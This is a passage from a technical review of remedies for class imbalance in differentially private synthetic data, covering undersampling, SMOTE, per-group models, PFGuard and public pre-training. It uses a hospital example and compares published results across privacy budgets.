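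One drawback of undersampling is that it discards data. The Adult census table has about 1,200 high-earning women, so balancing its four sex-and-income groups would keep about 4,800 records, or 15%. The same privacy noise would then be about seven times as large relative to the data. This is consistent with the accuracy loss Zuo and colleagues saw when they balanced the data for DP-CTGAN.

The procedure also weakens the privacy guarantee, which Bullwinkel and colleagues do not account for. Adding one person to the smallest cell raises the target size by one, so the procedure keeps one more record from each of the other three cells. One person can therefore change four records, and by group privacy a nominal ε of 1 could mean a guarantee as weak as ε = 4. A data holder can avoid this by calculating a sampling rate for each cell from noisy counts, then keeping or discarding each record independently.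 The noisy counts use a little of the privacy budget.

### Copying the rare records

Duplicating rare records avoids throwing data away, but it multiplies each rare person's influence. Suppose the hospital, with 50 scans of the rare disease and 9,950 others, equalises the classes by including each diseased scan 199 times. If one of those patients had never visited, the dataset would be missing 199 records instead of one. A private count must hide that whole difference, so its noise must be 199 times as large:

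| At ε = 1 | Original data | Each diseased scan included 199 times |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased scans | 50 | 9,950 |
| Other scans | 9,950 | 9,950 |
| Average noise in a count | 1 | 199 |
| Noise relative to the diseased scans | 2% | 2% |
| Noise relative to the other scans | 0.01% | 2% |

Copying leaves the disease exactly as hard to detect as before and makes everything else harder. If the hospital ignored the copies and added noise for a single record, the disease would stand out clearly, but the guarantee for those 50 patients would be ε = 199. Rosenblatt, Lut and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance*, prove the general rule. Adding N copies to a class of n records multiplies ε by N/n, rounded up, plus 1. (They multiply δ by the same factor, but by the group privacy formula it grows much faster.)

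SMOTE, a widely used alternative, creates artificial minority records instead of exact copies, placing each one between a real minority record and one of its nearest minority neighbours. One person can be a near neighbour of many others and so influence many artificial records. In an example with 10,000 records, 25 columns and one artificial record per real one, the researchers calculate that a nominal ε of 1 becomes about 213.

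In practice, SMOTE also exposes the people it is meant to help a classifier recognise. *SMOTE and Mirrors* (2025) describes an attack that reconstructs minority records from SMOTE's output. Every record it reconstructs is real, and at realistic levels of imbalance it recovers nearly all the minority records.

Another option is to give rare examples more weight during DP-SGD. Weighting before clipping doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because clipping still limits each example's contribution. But clipping also removes most of the extra weight. If the hospital multiplies a diseased scan's gradient of length 0.5 by 199, the result has length 99.5, and clipping cuts it to 1, for an effective weight of 2. A gradient already at the limit gets no extra weight, and badly learned classes tend to have long gradients. Kim and colleagues point out that a larger clipping length would preserve the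 weights but would also require more noise.

### Balancing the output

The hospital can also leave its records as they are and request equal numbers from each class after training, which is post-processing and costs no privacy. Rosenblatt, Lut and colleagues tested this with GEM, which trains a neural network to match noisy tables of counts. They used eight small datasets, with between 8.6 and 130 majority records for each minority record, and trained XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, on the balanced output. The table gives the average rank among four private methods, over all datasets and five budgets from ε = 0.05 to 5:

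| Private method | Average rank on worst-class accuracy (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Balanced GEM data, then XGBoost | 1.45 |
| Logistic regression with class weights | 2.59 |
| Logistic regression without weights | 2.89 |
| Neural network with class weights, trained with DP-SGD | 3.37 |

Ranks do not measure how well the best method performed. GEM's results at small ε were best on the two datasets with the most minority records, about 260 and 390, which suggests that the absolute number of rare records matters a lot. GEM also does not handle many columns well, so the researchers chose datasets with few enough columns for it.

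The same study shows that a minority class can be lost even without differential privacy. One dataset has only about 32 minority records among 4,177. An ordinary XGBoost classifier found 2% of the minority cases in the test data. Logistic regression with SMOTE found 72%, but only about 2% of its positive predictions were correct. If a private generator failed on this class, that would not show that privacy had erased it.

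Other corrections come after the private step. Angelozzi and Arcolezi applied standard fairness methods to classifiers trained on synthetic data from AIM, at budgets from ε = 0.05 to 20. Reweighting the synthetic records reduced the gap between groups in positive predictions but lowered accuracy somewhat. Adjusting the trained classifier's predictions gave the best balance of fairness and accuracy. The effect of methods that altered the synthetic training data depended little on ε, so part of the gap seems to arise in the classifier and to be correctable there.

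These results measure gaps between groups, so they do not show whether any class became easier to recognise. The main experiments also tuned the adjusted predictions on real records without privacy protection. One method, which transforms the data to make the groups look alike, occasionally erased an entire outcome class on the COMPAS records.

### A separate model for each group

Rosenblatt, Stoyanovich and Musco (2024), in *A Simple and Practical Method for Reducing the Disparate Impact*, fitted MST, GEM and AIM separately to each demographic group in census data, then combined the synthetic records in proportion to group size. They took the group sizes from public data, so every model got the full privacy budget. Andrey and colleagues later tested the same method with noisy estimates of group sizes.

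Whether splitting helps depends on how much a group differs from everyone else and how much noise its own data must absorb. In the invented survey with ten white respondents for every Black one, a single model with no link between race and education put the Black respondents' degree rate 18 points too high. If that group has only 50 people, a separate model counts its degrees with average noise of 1/ε people:

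| ε | Average error, one noisy count | Average error if the model needs 20 equally noisy counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 points | 40 points |
| 0.2 | 10 points | 200 points (useless) |

Splitting does better at both budgets when there is only one count. But a useful generator needs many counts and has to divide its budget among them, and splitting then does worse even at ε = 1. For a group of 18,000, the error with 20 counts at ε = 1 would be only about 0.1 points.

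The researchers tested ε from 0.01 to 5 on a task of predicting who is employed. For ε of 1 or more, splitting changed overall accuracy by at most 2%, and it seemed to do real harm only below ε = 0.1. They also measured parity error, the sum of the relative errors for each group and for the whole population. Splitting GEM by group substantially reduced parity error at nearly every budget, and split GEM was the best of the three generators at ε of 1 or less.

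Results conflict on whether a single AIM model or separate models work better. Judged by column averages, a single model had lower parity error at small budgets, and separate models did better at large ones. Judged by three-column tables, separate models were much better below ε = 1 but sometimes worse at larger budgets. Andrey and colleagues found that separate models were worse at ε = 1 and better at ε = 10, which agrees with the results for column averages.

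The method also needs reliable group sizes. The researchers acknowledge that a hospital may not have public counts, and noisy estimates like those of Andrey and colleagues would be far too rough for 50 patients at ε = 1.

### Balanced training inside the teachers

Kim and colleagues' method, *PFGuard*, oversamples rare groups without weakening the formal privacy guarantee. Like PATE, it splits the data among many teachers. Each teacher draws training batches in which every group is equally likely to appear. With ten teachers, each would have about five of the hospital's diseased scans and would train on them repeatedly.

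A patient's scan might therefore be used thousands of times to train one teacher, but, as in PATE, it influences only that teacher, so the noise needed for a given ε stays the same. This argument depends on the teachers having separate data, and several of the PATE-GAN implementations that Ganev and colleagues audited did not keep the data separate.

Repeating records adds no variety, so a teacher with five diseased scans still learns from only five examples. The researchers recommend using no more teachers than there are records in the smallest group, so that each teacher can expect to get at least one. They tested this limit on MNIST with 1,000 teachers by making the 8s rarer. Accuracy on the 8s fell noticeably once there were fewer than about 1,200, or roughly one per teacher, but it stayed above that of the same generator without balanced batches.

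They also compared *PFGuard* with other remedies on their rotated digits, using GS-WGAN as the generator. The numbers are Fréchet Inception Distances, so lower is better:

| Subgroup | GS-WGAN, ε = 10 | With *PFGuard*, ε = 10 | With reweighting, ε = 13 | With DPSGD-Global-Adapt, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority class, majority group | 96 | 115 | 139 | 168 |
| Majority class, minority group | 155 | 149 | 178 | none generated |
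| Minority class, majority group | 90 | 80 | 128 | 126 |
| Minority class, minority group | 101 | 72 | 111 | none generated |

*PFGuard* improved three of the four subgroups, most of all the one that is a minority in both respects, but made the largest subgroup worse. Reweighting needed more training steps, which raised ε to 13, and still gave worse images for every subgroup. DPSGD-Global-Adapt, which Esipova and colleagues designed for classifiers, can help a private classifier recognise a rare class, but the private generator trained with it produced no rotated digits at all.

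Classifiers trained on the *PFGuard* images had the same overall accuracy as before, 92.7%, and the largest gap between groups fell from 17 to 6 points. The researchers averaged the best three of ten runs because the competing methods often failed, so these figures are a better guide to what the method can achieve than to what a single run would deliver.

Results at ε = 1 are less impressive. On the Adult records, adding *PFGuard* to PATE-GAN cut the largest gap between men and women from 19 points to 8, while ROC-AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.76. On CelebA, the researchers trained classifiers on images from two other private, teacher-based GANs to tell men from women. The smaller class makes up about a third of the test images.

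| Generator, ε = 1 | Accuracy, smaller class | Accuracy, larger class | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-PATE | 2.3% | 99.1% | 50.7% |
| G-PATE with *PFGuard* | 37.8% | 65.5% | 51.7% |
| DataLens | 23.4% | 91.2% | 57.3% |
| DataLens with *PFGuard* | 27.6% | 91.7% | 59.7% |

The worst class improved with both G-PATE and DataLens. With G-PATE, though, the classifier performed at chance before and was still near chance afterwards, and the gain came only from predicting the smaller class more often. The gain with DataLens was smaller but real.

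*A Bayesian Nonparametric Framework for Private, Fair, and Balanced Tabular Data Synthesis* (Fazeliasl, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer generator for tables that lets the user set the group proportions directly and handles protected attributes with more than two values. The generator accounts for privacy per column, so its ε is not comparable with the ε of a guarantee that covers a person's whole record.

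### Public data

Pre-training on public images improves average accuracy more than any other remedy. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) pre-trained a diffusion model on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, then fine-tuned it privately on CIFAR-10 (*Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images*). Classifiers trained on the model's synthetic images at ε = 10 reached 88.0% accuracy, compared with 51.0% for the previous best method.

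That is an average over ten equal classes. Up to four classes could be at zero with an average of 51.0%, but only one with an average of 88.0%. The result therefore rules out the worst failures but doesn't show how much the weakest class gained. The same is true of the average that Gong and colleagues reached with pre-trained models at ε = 1.

In principle, public data can help a rare class more than any rebalancing method can, because it loosens the limits that the privacy guarantee itself imposes. Feldman's cap on a private model's accuracy for a rare example depends on q, the chance of labelling it correctly without having seen it. If public scans of the same disease raise q from 10% to 70%, the cap at ε = 0.2 rises from 12% to about 86%, and this uses none of the hospital's privacy budget.

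If the public data contains nothing like the minority, q stays near 10% and the cap hardly changes. Pre-training can teach the model general features, such as edges and the outline of a lung, which leaves less to learn from the private scans. But the model still has to learn from the hospital's 50 patients, through the same noise, what distinguishes the disease.

CIFAR-10 can't test this case, since most of its classes have close counterparts in ImageNet. The retinal scans in OCTMNIST are a better test because they look nothing like ordinary photographs, and many of the public models tested by Gong and colleagues collapsed on them.

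Pre-training on public images of the right general kind may not be enough to protect minority classes either. Archbold and colleagues pre-trained their face generator on unlabelled computer-rendered faces, and the rarer groups in FairFace still lost more at ε = 10. Nobody appears to have removed one class from the public data and measured the effect on that class after private fine-tuning. That experiment would show whether pre-training protects rare classes in general or only those the public data already covers.

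Using public data to balance groups can also harm minorities. For data without group labels, *PFGuard* compares the private images with a small public reference set and samples underrepresented images more often. In the digit experiments, a reference set a tenth the size of the training data was enough to make group sizes nearly equal. But a reference set with no examples of a minority would give that minority almost no weight, so the teachers would train on even fewer of its examples than they would without reweighting.

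### Remedies at ε of 1 or below

| Remedy | Effect on the guarantee | Evidence at ε of 1 or below |
|---|---|---|
| Undersampling | Up to four times ε, unless noisy counts set the sampling rates | Prevented a class from vanishing in one private autoencoder at ε = 1; lowered accuracy with DP-CTGAN |
| Copying or SMOTE | Multiplies ε, often by hundreds | No benefit once the noise matches |
| Balanced draws from GEM | None | Best of four private methods on average |
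| Separate models per group | None if group sizes are public | Helps GEM; mixed for AIM |
| *PFGuard* | None if the teachers' data is separate | Narrower gaps on Adult; small or doubtful gains on CelebA |
| Public pre-training | None for the private records | High average accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1; no class results |

Requesting equal numbers of examples from each class is the safest choice at these budgets, because it uses no extra privacy budget and can't make the generator worse. It changes only the number of examples, so if the generator has learned a rare class badly, the examples of that class will still be poor. Separate models and balanced teachers can improve what the generator learns, but both need enough rare records to outweigh the noise, so the evidence for them is strongest for groups of hundreds or thousands of records.

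Only public data can help much with groups of about 1/ε records, and the same is often true of unlabelled modes. The hospital can balance healthy and diseased scans, but it can't increase the share of the lower-lung form if its records don't distinguish that form from the other one.
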